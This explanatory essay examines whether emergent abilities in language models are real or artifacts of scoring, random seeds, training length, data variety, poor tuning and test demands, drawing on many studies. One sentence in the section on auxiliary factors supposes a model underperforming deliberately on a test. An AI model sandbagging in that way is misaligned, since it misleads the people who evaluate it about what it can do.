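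A short test can also make a low score look like zero. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of getting every question wrong on a 100-question test. When Schaeffer and colleagues wrote many more questions, every GPT-3 model they tested did better than chance, even on the strict measure.

The pattern extended beyond arithmetic. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative set of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the right answer exactly. The other gives full credit if the right option of a multiple-choice question has the highest probability and no credit otherwise. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks vanished under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from assigning 100% to the right option. The researchers also created an apparent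 jump in small networks' ability to reconstruct images. The networks were improving steadily, but the researchers counted only the images whose error fell below a cutoff.

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching can disguise gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that among small models, the larger ones assigned more probability to the right answer even though their scores were no better. But they doubted that exact matching fully explained the sudden gains, because the steps before the final answer also improved suddenly.

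### What partial credit leaves unexplained

Whichever measure is used, a model with *p* = 0.8 still gets the whole ten-token answer wrong about nine times in ten, and someone who needs the sum can't use an answer with two wrong digits. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, argues in an explainer on the dispute that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. CSET adds that researchers devised the smooth measures only after they knew about the jumps. It also reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives described the work of Wei and colleagues as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". Schaeffer and colleagues did not go that far, and wrote that nothing in their paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

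The right scoring rule depends on the ability being tested. Exact matching is an insensitive test of whether a model has learned anything about addition, because a model that has learned a good deal will usually still fail. But it does measure whether a model can reliably add long numbers, and the small model's failure shows that it cannot. Partial credit shows only that this failure could have been expected.

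Partial credit can also mislead. If a model adds 4,821 and 3,187 and answers 9,008 instead of 8,008, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 1,000. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions whether token edit distance is a suitable measure of arithmetic and denies that the jumps disappeared. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) tried edit distance on a word-unscrambling task. It improved steadily at first and then leveled off, and it was only weakly related to the number of words that models got exactly right. It also barely distinguished hard questions from easy ones. On a task like that, a forecaster could predict edit distance perfectly and still not know when models would start to succeed.

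### A threshold in the training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for sudden gains that would still appear under a different scoring rule. They trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, and gave them 12 tests. Scores on eight tests improved steadily as the training loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to climb. Those four were MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects; C-Eval, its Chinese counterpart; and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

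For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two smooth measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability of the right option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved before the threshold, but only toward the score a model gets by giving every option the same probability. With four options at 25% each, that score is (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The early models did worse than this because they put too much probability on wrong options. A model can reach 0.75 without knowing anything about the questions, so a smooth improvement in the Brier score can come from better guessing.

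This is good evidence that the jumps on the two exams are more than products of a scoring rule. Du and colleagues did not run the smooth measures on the mathematics problems, where the score still depends on an exact final answer, so the scoring rule could still explain the jump there. They attribute the threshold to the difficulty of the tests. RACE, a reading test and one of the eight tests on which models improved steadily, has much the same multiple-choice format as MMLU, which makes it less likely that the format alone caused the threshold on MMLU.

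For a fixed amount of training text, a threshold in the loss also implies a threshold in model size. The loss of a model with *N* parameters is roughly *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α, where *L*∞ is the loss that remains at any model size, and *N*₀ and α are constants fitted to data. The loss drops below a threshold η once *N* is larger than *N*₀ × (η − *L*∞)^(−1/α). Scores start to rise only at that size, even though the loss may fall smoothly throughout. More training text also lowers the loss, so it moves the threshold to smaller models. Du and colleagues trained 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed near chance on all four tests. Someone who saw only those results might conclude that the models were too small, when they had actually been trained on too little text.

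### Luck in training

Nearly all of these graphs show only one model at each size. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting parameters and the random order in which it goes through the training data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when researchers train the same model many times with different seeds.

Researchers trained 200 small networks at each of several sizes to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful networks grew gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one network per size would probably have seen a jump too. On a related counting task with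 the same data and settings, performance rose suddenly with size for some random seeds and almost linearly for others.

When one model fails at a task, that is only weak evidence that other models of its size would fail too. Suppose 30% of training runs at a certain size produce a model with a skill. A developer who trains one model has a 70% chance of getting one without the skill, and a developer who trains three has about a one-in-three chance that all of them lack it. Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest size at which any run succeeded was well below the size at which most runs did. Single-layer networks added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but never managed longer ones, however wide the networks were. The task therefore did require a minimum size, but training one model at each size would usually have overestimated it.

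When the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a smooth measure, the networks still fell into two groups, so strict scoring did not cause the split. This is evidence against the view that every jump disappears under a better measure, and against the view that each ability appears at a fixed network size.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took two of Alibaba's models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion and with 1.5 billion parameters, scrambled the last layers and retrained each model with 80 different seeds on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not produce a valid answer letter, and the other scored 25% or more. The larger model's runs all scored at about the level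 of guessing or above. Much of the split therefore came from an auxiliary task demand, something a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. The smaller model had to relearn how to answer a multiple-choice question before the test could measure what it knew. It is still unknown whether full training of today's largest models is as sensitive to the seed.

### How often the trend is reliable

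Sudden jumps in scores would matter less if most tasks improved predictably. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a simple curve as training loss fell, which would make small models a guide to larger ones. Scores followed such a curve on 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, they got worse, changed direction, fluctuated, showed no trend or stayed low before a breakthrough.

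The earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024), fitted its curve to the average error over 17 tasks. The two results are compatible because an average can change smoothly even when many of the individual tasks' errors do not. A developer may therefore know quite well how good the next model will be overall without knowing which particular tasks it will be able to do.

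Small changes in a test can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, one group's models improved along a smooth curve, while the other group's scores changed direction. The groups had used different numbers of answer options, among other differences. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one group saw no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues drew on just two projects, and they think better methods may make such trends more reliable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are especially sensitive to training settings, so poor settings may also cause some of the irregularity.

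Training loss is a better guide to a model's abilities when developers keep the training data the same. Du and colleagues found that, on their data, models with equal loss got about equal scores whatever their size. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025) varied one ingredient of training at a time and studied how a model's loss on one body of text, including the text of tests, relates to its loss on another. Changing the training data shifted this relationship substantially. Changing how the software splits text into tokens had a minor effect, as did replacing the usual network architecture with Mamba, which is quite different. If this holds generally, extra parameters matter mainly because they lower the loss, and a smaller model that reaches the same loss on the same data should have much the same abilities. Even then, it might not be possible to predict which abilities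 come with a given loss.

The results of Zhao and colleagues suggest an exception. Their 80 retrained models formed a single smooth cluster when ranked by training loss, but separate clusters when ranked by loss on MMLU. So near the point where a skill first becomes learnable, models with almost the same training loss can differ in whether they have it. Their models had been partly scrambled and then briefly retrained, so the exception might be rarer in ordinary training.

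### When larger models do no better, or do worse

Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tests, a pattern called inverse scaling. TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people would answer falsely because of a common misconception. Wei and colleagues report that larger GPT-3 models repeated more human falsehoods. This is understandable, since a model that imitates human writing better also imitates its mistakes. The test was also built from questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong.

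DeepMind's Gopher models then showed a different pattern on a multiple-choice version of the test. The small models did no better than chance, but the largest, with 280 billion parameters, scored more than 20 points above it. Researchers have since found other tasks on which scores fall and then recover as models get larger, forming a U-shaped curve. Someone who had tested only the models whose scores were falling would have wrongly predicted an even lower score for the largest one.

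Zhao and colleagues describe one way such a curve can arise. On their counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as networks grew, then rose again. The average fell because a smaller share of networks had learned to count. Among those that had learned, accuracy never fell. The effect of size also depended on how the networks were enlarged, since in some of this range wider networks did worse while deeper ones did better.

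Scores that stay flat as models grow are harder to interpret than scores that fall, because they may still rise in larger models. In 2022, Wei and colleagues listed dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. Many involved abstract reasoning, such as chess and difficult mathematics.

### The same reasoning in two languages

Scores can also stay flat as models get larger because something other than reasoning is limiting them. *ADAGE* (Haj Ahmed and Grissom, 2026) uses proverbs to test analogy. A model reads a short modern story and chooses which of four proverbs fits it. In one Japanese example, a teacher checks exam papers twice for errors, and the right proverb is about tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Another option praises the wisdom of age, which sounds related but doesn't fit the story. The researchers collected proverbs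 from Arabic, Amharic and Japanese sources instead of translating English ones. They gave 14 models with up to 35 billion parameters both this test and an existing English proverb test with five options.

Google's Gemma 3 series, which has five sizes, gives the longest comparison within one family over a wide range:

| Gemma 3 model (parameters) | English | Arabic | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 18.4% | 24.5% | 24.0% |
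| 1 billion | 32.0% | 30.0% | 27.8% |
| 4 billion | 62.4% | 50.6% | 30.3% |
| 12 billion | 81.3% | 65.3% | 39.2% |
| 27 billion | 83.0% | 70.1% | 41.3% |
| *Guessing* | *20%* | *25%* | *25%* |

In Arabic, scores climb from chance (25%) to 70.1%. In Amharic, a language of Ethiopia with much less text available for training, most of the 14 models stay close to 25%. Haj Ahmed and Grissom conclude that the models lack competence in Amharic rather than the capacity to reason. The English and Arabic results support this, because the larger models can clearly match a story to a proverb in those languages. In Amharic, the models also spread their wrong answers almost evenly over the three wrong proverbs, whereas in Arabic they more often chose the ones that the researchers had selected to be tempting. Someone who tested these models only in Amharic might have concluded that size does little for analogical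 reasoning.

Calling the Amharic results near chance is too strong for Gemma 3, though. The test has 716 questions, so a model that guessed would usually score within about three points of 25%. The two largest Gemma models score far above that range, and scores improve with each increase in model size. The Amharic curve looks more like a late start than a flat line, although five points are too few to show how far it would rise.

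Some of the difficulty may also come from the questions. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote the stories, and the automatic checks flagged 35% of the Amharic items, compared with 4% of the Arabic ones. When the researchers removed the flagged items, the scores of the top five models changed by at most 1.3 points. The smallest Gemma model chose option D in 89.6% of cases, so its score is almost no evidence of how well it understands proverbs in any language.

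### Few points and changing recipes

Most model series include only a few sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues had four GPT-3 models, and Gemma 3 has five. *Where Larger Models Excel* (Lin and Huang, 2026) compared two pairs of models on tests of mathematics, physics, chemistry and programming. Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 59.4% with 8 billion parameters and 65.8% with 32 billion. GPT-OSS averaged 59.5% with 20 billion and 66.9% with 120 billion. Two sizes are too few to show whether scores rise in a straight line, jump or are about to level off. On all six wordings of the car-wash question, the smaller GPT-OSS model answered "walk" and the larger one answered "drive". A single question can therefore suggest that an ability appeared suddenly when the average over many questions rose by about seven points.

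Longer series usually combine models from different developers or years, so the models differ in more than size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, the PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. PaLM's training data contained more computer code and more languages, and it processed numbers digit by digit. Wei and colleagues note that nobody had tested these differences separately because it would have cost too much. On the proverbs in Arabic, Cohere's Aya Expanse, with 8 billion parameters, scored 53.5%, and an older Aya model of the same size scored 44.4%. Haj Ahmed and Grissom credit Aya Expanse's training on many languages. The choice of prompt can also change which of two models scores higher.

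Because of these differences, it is risky to conclude that a model lacking an ability needs more parameters. The 2022 list of tasks that PaLM failed with 540 billion parameters included difficult mathematics. GPT-OSS-120B, with less than a quarter as many parameters, scored its 66.9% on a set of tests that included competition mathematics. The tests were not the same, but the later model did not need PaLM's size to do mathematics of that kind. It had newer training and wrote out long chains of thought before answering.

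## Experiments on small networks trained for the purpose

To find out what gave PaLM its lead over older models, researchers would have had to train a huge model several times. Such tests take much less compute on a small network. Researchers invent an artificial task, generate all the training data and change one quantity at a time, such as the length of training or the variety of the examples. Because they know every question in the training data, they can be sure that the test questions are new.

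In several of these experiments, a network failed a test and later passed it without having grown at all.

### A network that generalizes long after it memorizes

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, varied only the length of training. Their task was modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, which is 126, so the answer is 13. Each number can be anything from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the kind of network behind language models, on 30% of them and tested it on the rest.

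The network soon answered every training question correctly but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the new questions rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalization is called grokking, and other researchers had first reported it in 2022. Anyone who stopped training after 5,000 passes would have concluded that the network could only memorize, and might have recommended a larger one.

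To find out what had happened, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number *a* into an angle, 2π*ka*/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It then combines the angles of *a* and *b* with formulas from trigonometry such as

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Going past a full circle leads back to the start, which is what taking a remainder requires. For each possible answer *c*, the network computes cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when *c* is right. With a single value of *k*, the best wrong answer would score about 0.998, so the network adds up the results for five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves all peak together only at the right answer. When the researchers removed these five frequencies from the network's output, it did no better than chance, whereas removing all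 the others instead made it do slightly better than the intact network.

They could then go back to saved copies of the network from earlier in training and measure how well each one did with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. This revealed three stages:

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Error on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorizes the training answers and makes no use of the five frequencies | High |
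| 1,400 to 9,400 | The general method forms | High |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers disappear | Falls suddenly |

The network would have failed a test after 1,000 training passes because it had no general method, and it would still have failed after 9,000, even though it had one by then. But the method was still improving in the last stage, so the loss of the memorized answers may not fully explain the late rise in accuracy.

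Millière and Rathkopf, who count the middle stage as hidden competence, consider the objection that this is too generous and that the network's competence is simply fragile. They reply that researchers can separate the general mechanism from the process that interferes with it. This is a good answer to the question of what the network has learned, but someone who needed a sum after 9,000 passes would still usually have received the wrong one.

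The general method eventually replaces memorization because of weight decay, a part of training that constantly shrinks the network's parameters. This favors the general method because it works with smaller parameters than the store of memorized answers does. With less weight decay, the networks took much longer to generalize, and without weight decay or a similar pressure they never did. With enough training data there was no delay, and errors on old and new questions fell together. If the two solutions compete, a network should also be able to lose its general solution and go back to memorizing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, reports that researchers looked for this "ungrokking" and found it.

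These measures would not have helped a researcher at pass 5,000 predict the change, because Nanda and colleagues learned which five frequencies to look for only by analyzing the finished network. They write that they have no general way to predict when such a change will happen. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers typically derive such measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier stages of training.

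### How many different tasks a network needs

Training longer on the same data does not always help, because the data may lack variety. Two groups studied this with in-context learning, in which a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. GPT-3's users relied on in-context learning when they put solved examples in a prompt.

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images, by scrambling the images and shuffling the labels. Every seven might be labeled "2" in one task and "5" in another. A transformer read a series of images with their labels and had to predict the label of the next image. It could not know a new task's labels in advance, so it had to learn them from the series.

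The network's behavior depended on the number of training tasks. With few tasks, it memorized them all, and extra examples in the series made no difference. With more tasks, the examples helped, but only on tasks from its training. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, the examples also helped on tasks it had not been trained on. After training only on digits, the network was given 99 labeled pictures of clothing and labeled the 100th correctly 62% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. A researcher who had tried only a few hundred tasks would have seen only memorization.

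Training time mattered here too. In one run the loss hardly moved for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Before the drop, the network got slightly worse at new tasks, which gave no sign of the improvement to come. Kirsch and colleagues ended a large set of runs at 50,000 steps, when some networks were still stuck, and they note that these might have improved with more training. Adding tasks made the delay longer, so a researcher who added variety to the data without training for longer could have seen the network fail. Using the same labels for a share of the examples in each training step removed the delay, apparently because it gave the network something easy to memorize first.

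The amount of information a network could carry forward from earlier examples predicted its success better than its number of parameters did. An LSTM, an older design that must compress everything it has read into a fixed-size memory, got 25% of the digits right after 99 examples, compared with 74% for the transformer.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a task for which they could calculate the best possible answers. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, **w**. The prompt held up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs **x** and an output

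*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₈*x*₈ + noise,

and the network had to predict the output for the next set of inputs. The researchers varied *M*, the number of different lists in the training data, and compared the network with two ideal methods.

One method averages the *M* training lists, giving each a weight proportional to exp(−*E*/2σ²), where *E* is the list's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise. No method does better on the training tasks, but this one does badly on a new list that isn't close to any of the training lists. The other method, ridge regression, doesn't use the training lists. It estimates **w** as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**, where X holds the inputs of all the examples, **y** holds their outputs and I is the identity matrix. It is the best possible method for new lists.

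With up to about 64 training lists, the network behaved like the method that knows only those lists, and it did poorly on new ones. With more lists, it moved gradually toward ridge regression. The effect of extra data, however, changed abruptly. With fewer than about 16,000 lists, training on more examples of the same lists moved the network away from ridge regression and made it worse on new lists. With more than about 32,000, the extra examples improved its results on new lists. Someone working below this threshold could have doubled the training data, seen results on new lists get worse, and concluded that more data would never produce the ability, although more data would have helped if it had included more lists.

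The threshold was also lower for a smaller network: one with four layers instead of eight had a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 lists. With 8,192 lists, further training would therefore push the small network toward the general method and the large one toward the training lists. A larger network can store more tasks, so it may need more variety before the general method has an advantage. Raventós and colleagues also trained the small network for four times as long, and its threshold did not move.

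Researchers could not have told from the training loss which networks had learned the general method. The method fitted only to the training lists has the lowest possible loss on them, so a network that generalizes has a slightly higher training loss. Among large language models trained on the same data, a lower loss usually goes with better abilities, but this experiment shows that a network with a higher training loss can generalize better.

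### Combining familiar parts

Even a varied training set contains only a small share of the possible combinations of words, facts and steps. People who know what "jump" and "twice" mean can obey "jump twice" the first time they hear it. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether networks could do the same. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, to turn simple commands into sequences of actions. The networks learned "jump" on its own and "twice" with other verbs, but mostly failed on "jump twice".

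*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), a review of this research, offers an explanation. The standard way of training networks assumes that new questions will statistically resemble the old ones, and a test with new combinations breaks this assumption. Many researchers concluded that networks need special machinery for handling combinations. But *Memorize or generalize?* (2018) reports that when many ordinary recurrent networks were trained on a different combination task, a minority developed a more compositional approach. As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with different random seeds, a researcher who trained only a few networks could easily have missed them.

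Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested whether more data and larger networks could do the job without special machinery. They mostly used multilayer perceptrons, plain networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. Each task combined several "modules", which were tables of numbers Θ₁, Θ₂ and so on. The network received an input **x** and a description of which modules to combine, and had to compute

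**y** = Ω ReLU((*z*₁Θ₁ + *z*₂Θ₂ + …)**x**),

where each *z* is the strength of a module, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a table that all the tasks share. Choosing three modules out of 16 gives 560 combinations, and choosing six out of 32 gives more than 900,000. The researchers trained the networks on some combinations and tested them on others.

The networks did better on new combinations as the number of training combinations grew. Once there were enough training combinations, adding layers or units also helped. With three modules out of 16, the networks' answers accounted for 95% to 100% of the variation in the correct outputs. This held for all six ways of describing the task, including a written instruction and a set of examples, although some descriptions required a larger network. A test of only small networks, or of networks trained on few combinations, would have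 supported the view that plain networks cannot combine what they have learned.

The result is a little surprising, because a larger network can also memorize more. Redhardt and colleagues proved that the number of units a general solution needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas memorizing every combination takes exponentially more. The general solution therefore becomes much simpler than memorizing as the number of modules rises. The proof shows that such a solution exists, but not that training will find it.

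Some failures came from the training data, not the size of the network. If a module never appeared in training, no network could use it, and if it appeared only rarely, networks did noticeably worse. Networks also failed if the modules fell into separate groups that never appeared together. Different sets of modules could then have produced exactly the same training data, so the data did not determine the right answer for a mixture of the groups. Lake and Baroni's test was hard by this standard, because their training data included "jump" only by itself, so a larger network might not have been the right remedy.

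Other experiments also suggest that variety in the training data matters. In *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025), a transformer learned to translate a word through a chain of languages. After training on a few hundred chains, it could handle about a million. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separately varied the amount and diversity of training data for networks that process images, and found that diversity, not the amount alone, determined how well the networks handled new combinations.

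A skeptic can reply, as *From Frege to chatGPT* acknowledges, that none of these networks really goes beyond its training distribution, because the researchers only made the training data broad enough for the test to fall inside it. The results of Redhardt and colleagues partly support this, since their network succeeded only when its training data covered the whole range of modules. Still, the network had never seen the combinations in the test, and getting them right is reasoning in the least demanding sense. The objection is stronger against the claim that networks can extend a rule to any case.

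### Concepts that a prompt does not yet reach

A network may have learned a concept that ordinary prompts cannot yet bring out. Core Francisco Park and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained image generators on simple artificial pictures that varied in concepts such as color and size. They asked for combinations that were not in the training data. For part of the training, a network failed to produce the right picture from an ordinary prompt but produced it when the researchers changed its internal activity directly. It apparently still lacked the connection between the prompt and the concept. A tester who used only prompts would have concluded that the network gained the ability later than it did.

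This kind of evidence can also confirm that a network lacks something. Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear decoder, a simple program, to identify which modules a task combined from a network's internal activity. The better the decoder worked, the better the network did on new combinations. In one version of the experiment, the input included the exact list of modules, but in the networks that failed, the decoder could no longer recover the list from the deeper layers. Because these networks lost information they had been given, a better description of the task would probably not have helped.

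They found a similar pattern in four existing image generators trained on real pictures. They prompted each generator for scenes such as a panda that has melons for eyes and wears a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on the kinds of scene whose parts a decoder could identify from the generator's internal activity. The decoder's accuracy accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. This is only a correlation, and a scene that is hard for some other reason might lower both the decoder's accuracy and the generator's success rate.

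### When a small model is only badly tuned

Small models can also fail because their developers chose poor training settings. A 2026 study of small-scale experiments by Lourie and colleagues showed how much poor settings can hide. They trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters on text from educational web pages instead of an artificial task. Their main experiment included more than 3,800 runs.

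They wanted to know whether very small models obey the formula that relates size to training loss in larger ones. Their version of it has a second term, for the amount of training text:

loss = ε + ζ/*p*^ι + η/*d*^κ,

where *p* is the number of parameters, *d* is the number of training tokens, ε is the loss that remains at any size, and the other Greek letters are constants fitted to data. Earlier researchers had found the formula unreliable in small models, and many concluded that useful experiments require larger and more expensive ones.

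Before training a model, a developer must choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, the amount of text in each update. Lourie and colleagues varied seven such settings at random. They fitted the formula to the best results at each size from 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked its predictions on larger models. They kept the model sizes the same and changed only how many combinations of settings they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, there was no sign of the formula. With 16, it was still too noisy to estimate. With 64, it was clearly visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate.

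Small models need such a long search because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. From these figures, one can work out the chance that a search finds at least one combination this good:

| Random combinations tried | 4 million parameters | 134 million parameters |
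|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28% | 73% |
| 16 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 64 | 99.5% | Nearly 100% |

A researcher who tries four combinations of settings at each size will probably find good ones for the large model and miss them for the small one. The small model will then look worse than it is. This could suggest that an ability appears only at large scale, when the large model was just easier to train. A search over four combinations is therefore an insensitive test of whether the formula holds.

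Other choices mattered less. How the researchers counted parameters, a subject of long dispute, made little difference. Gradually lowering the learning rate at the end of training cut the formula's prediction error on the largest model by 98%, but the pattern was recognizable even without this step. A thorough search is also practical at this size, since a single run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs with 4 million.

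The formula fits small models, but extending it very far is risky. Lourie and colleagues fitted it several times to separate samples of 128 runs per size. The fits agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because the estimates of ε varied widely. The same problem arose when they compared two versions of the transformer that differ in where they place the normalization step. One version, pre-norm, did better at the sizes tested. When the researchers assumed that both versions had the same ε, they predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead at larger sizes. When they let each version have its own ε, the same measurements led them to predict that the other version would eventually overtake it.

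Even an accurate formula predicts only the training loss, not the size at which a model starts to pass a reasoning test.

### From small networks to deployed models

These experiments show that short training, uniform data or poor settings can make a network fail a test, but not how often they cause a deployed language model to fail.

One obstacle is that nobody controls a deployed model's training data in the same way. Raventós and colleagues could count the tasks in their training data because they had made them. They point out that it is unclear how to divide a huge text collection into tasks or measure its variety, so their threshold of between 16,000 and 32,000 tasks has no known equivalent for a language model. The same difficulty applies to Redhardt and colleagues' work on combinations. To check whether training data cover the possible combinations, a researcher has to know the parts,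 which are mostly unknown for real text.

The small network's training also differs from that of large models. It went through the same 3,800 or so modular addition questions as many as 40,000 times, while developers commonly train large models on most of their data only once. Researchers have observed grokking outside arithmetic, but this is not enough evidence to assume a language model that fails today would pass after longer training on the same text. Nanda and colleagues add that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a network with one mechanism for one task, whereas large models contain many mechanisms for much harder tasks.

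Results from larger models trained on real data are also less clear-cut. Uselis and colleagues tested two widely used vision models, DINO and CLIP, and found that they handled new combinations better than chance but imperfectly. Redhardt and colleagues cite several studies from 2023 to 2025 in which language models could often solve the parts of a problem but not the whole, a gap that did not close as the models grew.

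Whether larger models handle new combinations better can even depend on how researchers use them. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an experiment in which Linlu Qiu and colleagues had language models turn sentences into a formal notation, with new combinations in the test. When the researchers trained the models further on the task, larger models generally did no better than smaller ones, and sometimes did worse. When they put examples in the prompt instead, larger models did better, but smaller models with the extra training still beat them.

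## The same model tested again with other prompts and scoring

When researchers retest a model, its size and training data stay the same, so a different result must come from the test or from chance. A retest is therefore a more direct way to find a missed ability than a comparison between models. But a new test can also raise *g*, the probability that a model without the ability passes. A good retest raises the test's sensitivity, *s*, without raising *g*.

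### Causes of failure outside the ability

Millière and Rathkopf describe three "auxiliary factors" that can make a model fail a test for reasons separate from the ability being tested. An auxiliary task demand is something else the task requires, such as understanding an unusual question. A computational bottleneck is a limit on how much the model can compute before it answers. Mechanistic interference occurs when another process disrupts a working method inside the network, as memorized answers did in the small network that learned modular addition.

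Similar problems arise in research on animals and people. An animal may recognize itself in a mirror but ignore a mark on its face because the mark doesn't bother it. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way.

Millière and Rathkopf demonstrate the bottleneck with an experimental model that can repeat its internal computation a variable number of times before producing a word. They gave it a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars to make lamps, but had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big. With the same sentence and parameters, the model favored "jars", which is wrong, after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more.

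A new prompt or scoring rule can remove a task demand, but it helps less with interference, because the conflict is inside the network. If a model is underperforming deliberately, a clearer question may not help either.

Millière and Rathkopf count a demand as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Researchers can test the first condition by experiment, but the second depends on how they define the ability, and they often disagree about that.

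### Easier and harder versions of one test

One way to test whether a model is sensitive to English grammar is to show it the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask it to answer 1 or 2 for the better one. Another is to compute the probability the model gives to each sentence, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability. Answering the question takes more than sensitivity to grammar, because the model also has to interpret the instruction, compare the sentences and give the number of the better one.

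Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested four abilities, each in a harder and an easier version:

| Ability | Harder version | Easier version |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy, using grids of digits | The model writes the missing digits | Researchers compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflection, or resisting a tempting wrong answer | The model writes the answer | Researchers compare the probabilities of the right answer and the tempting one |
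| Predicting the last word of a passage | A prompt asks which word comes next | Researchers measure the word's probability directly after the passage |
| Grammar | A prompt asks which of two sentences is more correct | Researchers compare the sentences' probabilities |

The tests covered 13 models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Models generally did better on the easier versions of the tests. This advantage was significantly greater in smaller models for analogy, word prediction and grammar, but for reflection it did not differ significantly between small and large models. On several tests, the advantage was about the same for Pythia models of every size.

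Hu and Frank also tested ten saved copies of OLMo 7B from different stages of its training. On analogy and word prediction, the model's improvement showed up earlier on the easier version of the test than on the harder one. The point at which an ability seems to appear, during training or as models get larger, therefore depends partly on the test. This supports nostalgebraist's suspicion that larger models score higher partly because tests detect their abilities more reliably. However, none of the 13 models had been further trained to follow instructions, so the effect could be smaller in models that have.

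Hu and Frank argue that reducing a test's demands is different from making it less difficult. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test more difficult, while turning the sums into word problems adds a demand even if the arithmetic stays the same. The distinction is reasonable, but their own results on reflective reasoning show that a less demanding version can also be too lenient. In one question, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat is $3, and the right one is $1.50. Larger models gave the tempting answers much more probability than the right ones. Small models gave the right answers slightly more probability than the tempting ones, but gave much more to unusual answers that were neither. A small model can therefore pass the less demanding version without any sign that it has worked out the price.

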